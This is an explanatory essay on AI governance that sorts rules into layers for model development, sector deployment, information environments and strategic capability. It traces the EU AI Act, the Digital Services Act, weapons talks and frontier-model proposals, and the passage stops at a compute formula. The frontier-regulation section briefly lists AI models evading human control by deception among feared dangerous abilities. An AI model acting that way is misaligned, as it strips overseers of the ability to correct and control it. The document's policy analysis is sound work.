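# Separate Rules for AI Development, Deployment, Information Environments and Strategic Capability

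## The four layers and who acts at each

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and contracts that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of its rules target one of four layers: model development; sector deployment, which is the use of AI in a sector such as medicine or hiring; the information environment, which is the channels through which people learn about public affairs; and strategic capability, which is the military, intelligence or economic power that a state gains from AI or denies to a rival. The layers are a way of sorting laws that different officials wrote at different times. No legislature has enacted this division, and some laws fit it badly.

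The word "layer" has a precedent in internet law. In 2000 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler divided internet activity into layers, including an infrastructure layer of cables and servers and a logical layer of software and protocols. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, starts from that framework in mapping AI governance. Unlike Benkler's layers, where software depends on the cables beneath it, governance layers don't stack, and one product can fall within several of them at once.

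One reason to separate the layers comes from *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025), which argues that a system for predicting how proteins fold carries very different risks from one that generates text, and needs different tests. The paper is mainly about different kinds of AI, but it also reports that generative tools are absorbing work that specialised systems used to do, such as medical imaging and fraud detection. This leads to a harder case, in which one model is used in settings that have almost nothing in common.

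### One model in four settings

Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a vast body of existing text. This is a foundation model, which buyers can adapt to many tasks; EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks patients in a hospital emergency department. The company uses the model to run its own chatbot, which people ask about an election. A military cyber unit licenses the model to look for weaknesses in an adversary's networks.

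During training, only the company can examine the model and change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A flaw introduced at this stage, or a dangerous ability such as skill at breaking into computers, carries over into every later product. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes this spread in its definition of systemic risk, which "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The usual instruments are capability tests, protection of the weights against theft, technical documentation and incident reports. Some laws reserve the heaviest duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold.

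In the hospital the main danger is that a seriously ill patient waits too long. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 39,375 cases that physicians in Thessaloniki had already graded on a five-level urgency scale. Agreement with the physicians, measured by a weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.467 for DeepSeek. The models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians had, but when predicting who needed a hospital bed, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted. Newer models have since replaced these, and the study compared the models' ratings with the physicians' judgement rather than with what later happened to the patients. The size of the gap between models still matters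 for regulation, because the firm that builds the tool chooses the model.

The hospital knows its own triage practice and patients better than the developer or the software firm does. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, point out that triage practice differs between hospitals and that staff learn much of it on the job, so a general model probably hasn't been trained on the local rules. When they showed GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, forty similar past cases alongside each new patient, its agreement with nurses' ratings in one set of hospital records rose from 0.562 to 0.654 on the same kappa scale. They also made twelve versions of each of about 200 patient records, changing only sex and race, and found that models' urgency ratings differed by sex, more strongly in some racial groups. A developer can test for such differences in general, but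 the hospital has to check whether they appear among its own patients. The instruments in this layer are therefore assessment of the tool before sale, human oversight and monitoring in use.

The chatbot can give the same wrong answer to a great many voters, even though it makes no decision about any of them. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that chatbots have given wrong voting facts and recommended candidates. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a larger test of 151,872 answers from seven AI products during the American midterm campaign. Accuracy varied considerably between products and between English and Spanish questions. The report is interim and comes from the group that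 commissioned the research, and differences between the underlying models could explain some of the variation. But a chatbot's operator also decides what it searches, which sources it cites and when it sends the user to an election office, so the operator can correct a good deal without retraining the model. Regulators at this layer rely on risk assessments, audits and transparency reports.

A military command and the government above it make the important decisions about the cyber unit. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, notes that buyers can customise foundation models for military applications. Governments use rules of engagement, legal review and procurement contracts to address the risk that an operation spills over into civilian networks or provokes retaliation. They rely mostly on export controls to address the risk that a rival obtains the same capability. The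 developer can refuse the sale or restrict it by contract, but may see very little of what the unit does with the model once it runs on the unit's own closed network.

| Governance layer | Setting | Who can best prevent harm | Main risk | Usual instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | A company trains the model | The developer | Flaws or dangerous abilities that pass into every later product; theft of the weights | Capability tests, security, documentation, incident reports |
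| Sector deployment | A hospital ranks emergency patients | The firm that supplies the tool, and the hospital | A seriously ill patient waits too long; unequal treatment | Assessment before sale, human oversight, monitoring in use |
| Information environment | A chatbot answers voters' questions | The company that runs the chatbot | The same false or slanted answer reaches many people | Risk assessments, independent audits, data access, transparency reports |
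| Strategic capability | A military unit searches enemy networks | The military command and its government | Civilian damage, escalation, a rival's gain | Rules of engagement, legal review, procurement contracts, export controls |

### Models, systems and the parties responsible

The company in the example trains a model, while the hospital buys a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model narrowly as trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models together with an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts.

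Sun and colleagues count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. This includes the weights and the small add-on that some methods of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) produce. It excludes the standing instructions that a firm writes for its chatbot and any database that the system consults while it runs. The forty past cases in the triage experiment are therefore outside the model, so a hospital can change its triage results a good deal without changing the model. Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are harder to classify because some are simple rules and others are trained. Sun and colleagues leave the trained ones as a "maybe" in one place but treat filters as parts of the system in another.

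Official texts are less precise than this. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, against 43 for an AI model. The AI Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model but does not define an AI model. Much of the official wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which in 2019 described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings and by 2024 also described it as the component that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD stated that it deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system, but European lawmakers then used very similar wording in the AI Act, whose purpose is to assign duties.

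Those duties fall on people in particular roles. A developer is whoever trains or substantially modifies a model. In EU law, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activity. In the example, the company is both the developer and the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the triage tool, and the hospital is the deployer. A voter who consults the chatbot at home has none of these roles, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

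These roles can change without any change in the technology. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose to one in an area that the Act lists as sensitive. If its personnel staff merely use the chat system to summarise CVs, it is much less clear whether the company becomes a provider. A hospital whose nurses began to ask a general assistant which patients to see first would face the same uncertainty. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, a 2026 paper on assessing compliance by role, states that the line between provider and deployer is rarely clear-cut because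 organisations adapt systems after delivery.

### What goes wrong when the boundary is unclear

Sun and colleagues predict that a vague line between model and system will place duties on the wrong party, make several parties carry out the same duties, and leave gaps in enforcement.

If an inspector told the hospital to document the text the company used to train its model, the duty would be misplaced. The hospital could not comply because it has never seen that text. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into automated checks, warns against this kind of mistake. A deployer's duty towards the original model is largely to rely on the provider's documentation and pass it on.

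Companies may also try to shift responsibility the other way. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that the model was inherently able to write sexual content. The court looked instead at what they had done with the model, including the instructions they wrote and how they configured its safety limits. Sun and colleagues' definitions lead to the same result, since the changes that mattered were to the system. The two developers have appealed.

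Two companies can end up assessing the same component because of how AI products are packaged. A company often sells a model together with filters and standing instructions and calls the whole bundle a "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level filters. If the filter counts as part of the model, the company that sells the model must assess it, and the software firm must assess it again as part of the triage tool. Both may then pay for the same test. Sun and colleagues recommend that providers state in their documentation where their model ends, and they add that bundling should never release a provider from its duties for the model inside.

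Gaps are the most serious of the three, and they take several forms. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, partly because OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The order applied to the service, but OpenAI had already trained the model on the data. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, but the company did not say publicly whether it had removed the data. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service. If a separate firm had run the chatbot, the authority would have been giving orders to a company with no power over the model's weights.

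Another gap appears when a minor change to one system can make another less reliable. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI tools from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. The first estimates surgical risk, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch a patient on the ward. The vendor of the first tool issues a routine update that makes it more accurate. The ward tool now receives numbers outside the range on which its vendor validated it, and it may miss patients who are getting worse, even though no one has changed it. The update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it triggers no new assessment. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, draft EU guidelines would allow regulators to treat several AI systems within a larger one as a single system, which is high-risk if any module is. This would help with classification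 but would not by itself settle which of the four vendors should have noticed the problem.

### Overlaps, and three questions to ask of any rule

Many products belong to more than one layer, so a clearer boundary would not make the layers separate. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search services. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The new duties apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI is therefore responsible for the model under the AI Act and for the search function under the Digital Services Act, and retraining the model could change its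 position under both.

AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, add to the overlap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that several sets of AI Act duties can apply to one agent at once, and that the firm building the agent depends on the model's provider for information about the model's behavior. Schnurr raises a case that the Act handles poorly, in which an agent with access to a company's files may end up doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, though nobody deployed it for that.

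Military use also overlaps with the other layers, although the law treats it separately. The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The cyber unit's tool is therefore exempt, but the company keeps its duties for the model it sells to civilian customers. Choices made in training still affect military use. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that no method reliably stops commercial models, or the personal data they contain, from contributing to military surveillance and targeting.

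Since the layers overlap, the name of a law is a poor guide to what it does. Three questions are more useful:

1. Which layer does the rule target?
2. What triggers it?
3. Who must comply?

The hospital's tool falls under sector deployment, and its intended purpose triggers the rules. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that prioritizes emergency patients as high-risk, even if it makes no diagnosis. Once the high-risk duties begin to apply in late 2027 or 2028, the software firm must comply as provider and the hospital as deployer. The Digital Services Act targets the information environment, and the size of a service's audience triggers its strictest duties. The company that runs the service must comply, whoever trained the model. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models target model development and bind the model's provider. But the Act excludes research,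 testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company can spend months training and testing a model before most of these rules apply.

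## Separate rules for products, platforms and weapons, 2016–2021

For most of the 2010s, developers built each AI model for one job. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes machine learning in 2012 as a set of separate research communities. Each worked on one type of input, such as images, text or speech, and most had their own methods and conferences. A model that read X-rays could not assess a loan application, so a regulator who knew a model's purpose knew a good deal about the harm it might do. It therefore made sense for different officials to write rules for different uses. In Europe, AI products came under a version of product-safety law and social media under platform law, while diplomats discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

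### The intended-purpose test

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, after a white paper and a public consultation that drew 1,215 contributions. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum*, most respondents wanted rules that varied with risk, and many thought officials should judge risk sector by sector. The Commission considered but rejected mandatory requirements for every AI system. It borrowed from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer declares what a product is for, checks it against legal requirements and puts a CE mark on it before sale.

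The draft's rules for a system depended on its "intended purpose". This meant the use the provider intended, including its context and conditions, as the provider described it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

Suppose a credit bureau builds a system that scores loan applicants and sells it to a retailer that lets customers pay in instalments. The bureau is the provider, and the retailer is what the draft called a "user" and the final Act calls a deployer. The bureau states in its instructions that the system's purpose is to estimate how likely a person is to repay. The draft's definition of AI included fairly simple statistical methods, so the bureau could not avoid the rules by using one of those instead.

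The next step is to find the risk class. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety part of a product that already needed outside certification, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appeared on a list of sensitive uses. The list included credit scoring because, the Commission reasoned, a score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and scoring systems may repeat old patterns of discrimination. Leech and colleagues give some basis for this worry, noting wide reporting that systems for credit, hiring and prison release seemed to reproduce racial bias. If the bureau sold much the same software to predict which customers might want a loyalty card, the high-risk duties would not apply, because that purpose was not on the list. The draft also exempted small firms that built a credit-scoring system for their own use, on the ground that they affected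 few people, although being turned down by such a firm could still harm an applicant.

The bureau then has to assess the system before selling it. For nearly all the listed uses, including this one, the provider does the assessment itself. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in a public EU database. The Commission said it relied on self-assessment because few outside auditors yet had the expertise. It planned outside checks only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

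Even after passing the assessment, the bureau would still have had to comply with data protection and consumer credit law. The draft stated that classifying a system as high-risk did not make its use lawful under other laws. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), wanted a third-party assessment to include the relevant credit and data protection rules before a system could carry the CE mark.

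Even within a single listed use, oversight of a score would have depended on what kind of company produced it. If a bank had built the same system, the assessment would have been part of ordinary banking supervision, and the bank's existing internal controls would have satisfied several of the new duties. Ceyssens (2021), in slides presenting the draft to a financial audience, explained that credit bureaus, which were not supervised under EU financial rules, would face the full set of requirements. Langenbucher (2021), in *A European regulation of credit scoring*, still found a troubling lack of standard rules for scoring agencies across the EU.

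The last step is to work out the continuing duties. The bureau had to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from misuse that it could reasonably foresee;
- train and test the system on data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete";
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- tell the retailer how accurate the system was and where it might fail;
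- design the system so that a person could understand its output and overrule it;
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

The retailer had fewer duties. It had to follow the instructions, feed in relevant data, watch how the system performed and keep any logs that were under its control. If it had reason to think the system had become dangerous, it had to stop using it and tell the bureau. If the retailer had begun using the scores to choose between job applicants, this new purpose would have made it the provider in place of the bureau.

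### What the test could not reach

This is a sensible way to regulate a credit-scoring system. The bureau knows what decision the score will support and roughly who will apply, so it can choose suitable data and run meaningful tests. The draft stated that testing need not go beyond what the intended purpose required, so a credit-scoring system would not have to be tested for unrelated capabilities such as writing malware.

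Foreseeable misuse was the only part of the test that covered uses beyond the declared purpose, and it was vague. In comments on the draft, recorded in the Council of the EU working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Italy asked whether providers should judge misuse by the technology available at the time or allow for ordinary progress. The answer matters a great deal for a model that gains new uses every few months, though it might matter little for a scoring system.

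The draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The closest it came was a recital stating that suppliers of components such as pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that built systems from them. Recitals explain a law but create no duties by themselves.

If the retailer licenses a general language model and instructs it to score applicants, the retailer has created a high-risk system for its own use and becomes that system's provider. It must show that the training data were representative and complete, although another company chose those data and has no clear duty to disclose them. The model's developer has declared no sensitive purpose, so it does not have the high-risk duties, even if a thousand other firms build scoring tools on the same model. Each firm would then have to find any flaw in the model separately, despite being poorly placed to do so.

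The Commission could not easily have fixed this later either. The draft allowed it to add new uses to the high-risk list without new legislation, but only within eight areas already named, such as employment and law enforcement. The list could not include a dangerous ability that a model had acquired in training if that ability was not tied to a particular use. This problem was already visible in 2021, because the year before, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task.

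### Platforms and the spread of content

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, four months before the draft AI Act. The proposal dealt mainly with material that users post. It kept an older EU rule that hosting services are not liable for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they learn of it. It also added duties that grew with a platform's size. The strictest applied to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services would spread illegal content, harm fundamental rights or be manipulated, for example through fake accounts. They would also have to undergo independent audits.

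The proposal dealt with AI mostly as a means of ranking, recommending and removing posts. It was based on the assumption that harm begins with something a person uploads and grows because of how the platform distributes it. A platform's duties therefore depended on the size of its audience, whereas the draft AI Act treated a credit-scoring system as high-risk however few people it scored, apart from an exemption for small firms. The proposal defined an online platform as a service that stores users' information and disseminates it to the public. A chatbot that composes a new answer for one person fits that definition badly, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in 2026.

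The European Commission meant the two proposals to cover separate issues, and the draft AI Act left the liability of platforms to the Digital Services Act. The draft AI Act required providers to make clear that people were talking to a machine, and it required anyone who used AI to make a realistic fake video to disclose this, with some exceptions. It also banned systems that used subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. For other kinds of manipulation of adults, the Commission pointed to data protection, consumer protection and digital services law. One heading in the list of high-risk uses mentioned "democratic processes", but the only entry under it covered tools that help judges research and apply the law. A system that recommended false stories about an election therefore fell under platform law.

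### Weapons and human control

The talks on autonomous weapons began before either proposal. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to halt the development of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework for them. Later that year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss these weapons. The 1980 convention restricts particular kinds of arms, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so it was a natural place to discuss a new one.

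Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 the member states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Two years later the states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, and its review conference in December 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

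The delegates mostly saw the danger in the weapon itself, when it selects and attacks a target without human intervention. They argued about how much human control was enough and how to define autonomy. They paid less attention to software that only suggests targets to an officer. An intrusion into a computer network is also hard to describe as a conventional weapon.

Diplomats and the European Commission both kept civilian and military AI separate. The diplomats did not want to restrict civilian research, and one of the eleven principles was that any measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The draft AI Act excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, because the Commission treated military use as a matter for the EU's foreign and security policy. As a result, none of the three sets of officials had the job of examining a model before anyone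 had assigned it a use.

### Earlier schemes with layers

Some scholars had been looking for a more general framework. Benkler (2000), in *From Consumers to Users*, treated content as a third layer of the information environment, above the physical and logical layers. He wanted people to take part in public conversation as "users" who could produce information as well as receive it. He feared that bad decisions at any layer would make the internet resemble television, with a few producers and a passive audience.

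Benkler's examples show why he needed all three layers. At the physical layer, American regulators gave existing broadcasters digital channels that could each carry up to five standard programmes, instead of licensing new broadcasters. At the content layer, two newspapers persuaded a court that members of a political forum could not post the papers' articles to criticise them. At the logical layer, a court had barred the distribution of software that unlocked DVDs, so a child could not copy a film clip for a school project even though copyright law might allow it. He proposed keeping some resources at each layer open to everyone and, where that was impossible, requiring that others be given access.

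In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) adapted the idea of layers to AI, proposing a technical layer of data and algorithms, an ethical layer of principles, and a social and legal layer of norms and legislation. They expected work on the technical layer to come soonest and legislation to take longest. They also repeated a warning from Oxford researchers that separate rules for algorithms, AI and robots could make connected problems look unrelated. The warning applies equally to the European proposals and the weapons talks, which divided AI by use instead. Gasser's later *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes AI governance as having many overlapping centres of decision-making, with no single body in charge.

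The four governance layers divide rules by what they regulate, which neither of these schemes does. Benkler divided a communication system into parts, and he used "information environment" to mean the whole system, while here it is one of four targets of regulation. Gasser and Almeida divided governance into kinds. A duty on the credit bureau to check its data for racial bias would involve all three of their layers, because it concerns data, rests on a principle of fairness and has the force of law. It would fall under only one of the four governance layers, sector deployment, because it regulates the use of AI in lending.

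In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) update Benkler's scheme with layers for AI infrastructure, for models and software, and for social uses. These layers help trace who supplies what to whom, and Sabbah and Uziel point out that companies such as Microsoft and Google now operate at every level. But the social layer includes both a hiring tool, which can keep an applicant from getting a job, and a public chatbot, which can mislead a whole electorate. The infrastructure layer groups advanced chips with power plants and cooling systems. Under the four governance layers, a ban on exporting those chips to a rival belongs to strategic capability, because the government aims to limit what another state can do with them.

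## General-purpose models become a regulatory category, 2021–2026

The 2021 draft based duties on a system's intended purpose, which left the developer of a general language model with almost none, since it could truthfully declare no particular purpose. Lawmakers could instead treat the model as having every purpose a customer might find for it, but its developer would then have to manage the risks of credit scoring, hiring, policing and exam marking.

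The EU's member governments leaned towards this broader approach in the version they agreed in December 2022. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) explain in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that a general-purpose system which "may" be used for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, even if its provider supplied only a pre-trained model. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. A paragraph in the terms of service might have been enough, although good faith would be hard to show for a product with millions of users.

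The draft's requirement that training data be representative and complete was another difficulty. Kretschmer and colleagues object that a representative dataset has to mirror some population, and that even a model trained on all the text on the internet has access only to what people chose to make public. The developer of a language model can't name that population the way a credit bureau can name the people who apply for credit, because the relevant population depends on how customers later use the model.

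In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a separate category, the foundation model, whose providers would have to reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" and document those they could not reduce. The proposal would have regulated the model itself, whatever its use, but it left open how far ahead developers had to anticipate risks.

### Two proposals from 2023

About two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, three legal scholars in Germany circulated *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023), which argued in detail that the law should generally regulate applications rather than the pre-trained model. They thought it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT's developers to anticipate every risk to health, safety and fundamental rights in every high-risk setting.

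They divided the people involved into groups and gave each group duties it could carry out. Developers pre-train a model, deployers fine-tune it for a specific use, professional and non-professional users generate output with it, and recipients see the result, for example in an advertisement. Their "deployer" is closer to what the final AI Act calls the provider of a system.

All models would have to meet some minimum standards. Developers would publish performance measures and disclose problems with harmful speech that they found during pre-training. They would also have to follow non-discrimination rules, including a version of the draft Act's rules on training data. Hacker and colleagues made this exception to their general approach because bias enters through text that developers collect from the internet.

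The heavier duties would fall on whoever used the model for something sensitive. If a company adapted a language model to score résumés, that company would have to run the risk management system. It would need information about the model to do this, so Hacker and colleagues wanted the law to require cooperation along the value chain. To address developers' concerns about trade secrets, they borrowed from pre-trial discovery in American courts, where each side must give the other relevant documents and a judge can limit who sees the confidential ones.

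Hacker and colleagues' last proposal was to extend parts of the Digital Services Act to large generative models. They concluded that the Act did not cover these models, even though experiments had shown that ChatGPT could still produce hate speech campaigns and the code for distributing them. The extended rules would include a way for people to report harmful output, priority for reports from expert organisations known as trusted flaggers, and full audits. Moderation would take place when the model generated the text, since removing a false story after it has spread is much harder.

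This plan works well when a company stands between the model and the harm, but less well when someone asks a general chatbot for help making a pathogen. In that case, no deployer has chosen a high-risk purpose, and the person asking is unlikely to do a risk assessment.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing tailored disinformation with little instruction, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The paper's contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

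The paper gave three reasons for regulating such models before anyone puts them to a particular use. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, so the developer may not know about them. Second, a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release. Third, models spread, as Meta's LLaMA did. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the model's weights, and within about a week people had posted them on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then used sample answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune LLaMA for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge later research suggesting that this method does not match the larger model's abilities, which weakens the Stanford example. But the leak alone shows why rules that apply only to a model's eventual users may come too late.

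Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of making developers comply. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities before release, scrutiny by outside experts, safeguards that depend on the test results, and reassessment when new information appears. Regulators would get information from mandatory reports, audits and protected whistleblowers. To secure compliance, a government could begin with voluntary certification and move on to fines, or require a licence to release a frontier model widely and perhaps to develop one. They thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities.

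The two proposals are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Hacker and colleagues were right that no developer can foresee every use of a model. But a list of dangerous abilities can be short, and a developer can test for them without knowing who the customers will be. The proposals still differ on what should happen when a test finds a dangerous ability. Under the frontier proposal, an authority might prevent the release, while Hacker and colleagues' plan relied on transparency, moderation and duties for particular uses.

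The frontier proposal also had weaknesses. Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 had the abilities they feared, so their case depended on a forecast. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise to write into law and that regulators lacked a robust set of tests. They also left out specialised models, such as one that other researchers had used to find over 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit such models better.

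### The bargain over the AI Act

By the autumn of 2023 the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Spain, which then chaired the Council of member governments, had made some progress with a graduated scheme in which more powerful models would face stricter rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the scheme met resistance in November, mainly from Germany, France and Italy, which were under pressure from their own AI companies.

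The governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The paper placed the risk in "the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". It opposed a two-tier approach to foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and intended use, along with the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body might check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and a system of them could follow only if developers repeatedly broke the code over an observation period and failed to correct the problem.

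The motive was partly industrial. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters (2023), in *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to compete with the best in AI. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined the start-up Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company. He argued that rules on model development would add administrative burdens that European start-ups lacked the resources to meet. This is a reasonable objection to giving every developer the same duties, but tiers can answer it by sparing small developers the heaviest ones.

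The joint paper also didn't fully follow its own principle, because it called for codes of conduct to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", which developers have to address in the model itself. The three governments therefore accepted that developers had work to do before any application existed. They disagreed with the Parliament mostly about whether the law should specify that work and penalise developers who failed to do it. AI experts warned the German government in a letter on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

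The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the rules. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law the following year, with Chapter V covering general-purpose models. The three governments lost on the two tiers and on sanctions, but they gained a central role for a code of practice, and the basic documentation duties resemble their model cards. The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to enforce them. This delay was similar to the observation period in the joint paper, although the Commission did not have to wait for repeated breaches before imposing a fine.

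Chapter V also contains much of both academic proposals. Its basic duties and the flow of information to customers are close to what Hacker and colleagues wanted, while its testing duties for the most capable models resemble Anderljung and colleagues' standards. The Act did not adopt licensing or extend the Digital Services Act to language models, and *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the Digital Services Act's reach over them as contentious. The Commission's 2026 designation of ChatGPT's search function filled part of this gap for one company.

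### Two tiers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content and give information to firms that build systems on the model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Eduverse, which explains the Act to education companies, calls this last duty the most relevant to its readers because they mostly build on models that other companies have trained. Under the 2021 draft, the retailer that turned a language model into a credit-scoring tool would have had no clear right to such information.

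Providers of free, open-source models have fewer obligations under the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examines the Act's effect on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that they need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model carries systemic risk. The requirements are presumably lighter because anyone can inspect an open model, although its weights do not reveal what data went into it or which tests the developer ran.

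The second tier is for models with systemic risk. Their providers must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, but the provider can try to rebut this.

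A company cannot always avoid these duties by keeping the model inside its own products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and supplies or starts using that system. This does not apply if the company uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to serving others, the model does not affect people's rights, and it does not carry systemic risk.

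The Code of Practice adds detail on how to carry out a good evaluation, which the Act mostly leaves out. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from companies and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that refuse must show it some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign but has the same duties under the Act.

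Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information. A Commission implementing regulation sets out how officials run evaluations and choose independent experts to help.

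The AI Office has presented the change as modest. It had been holding technical discussions with providers since 2025, and the European Commission calls these its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. Starting with discussions may be sensible while the Office is still learning how companies test their models. It also means outsiders will see little of the early enforcement, though Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal investigations.

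### Counting the computation

A developer can work out which tier to expect before training begins. For a typical language model, the computation needed for training is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

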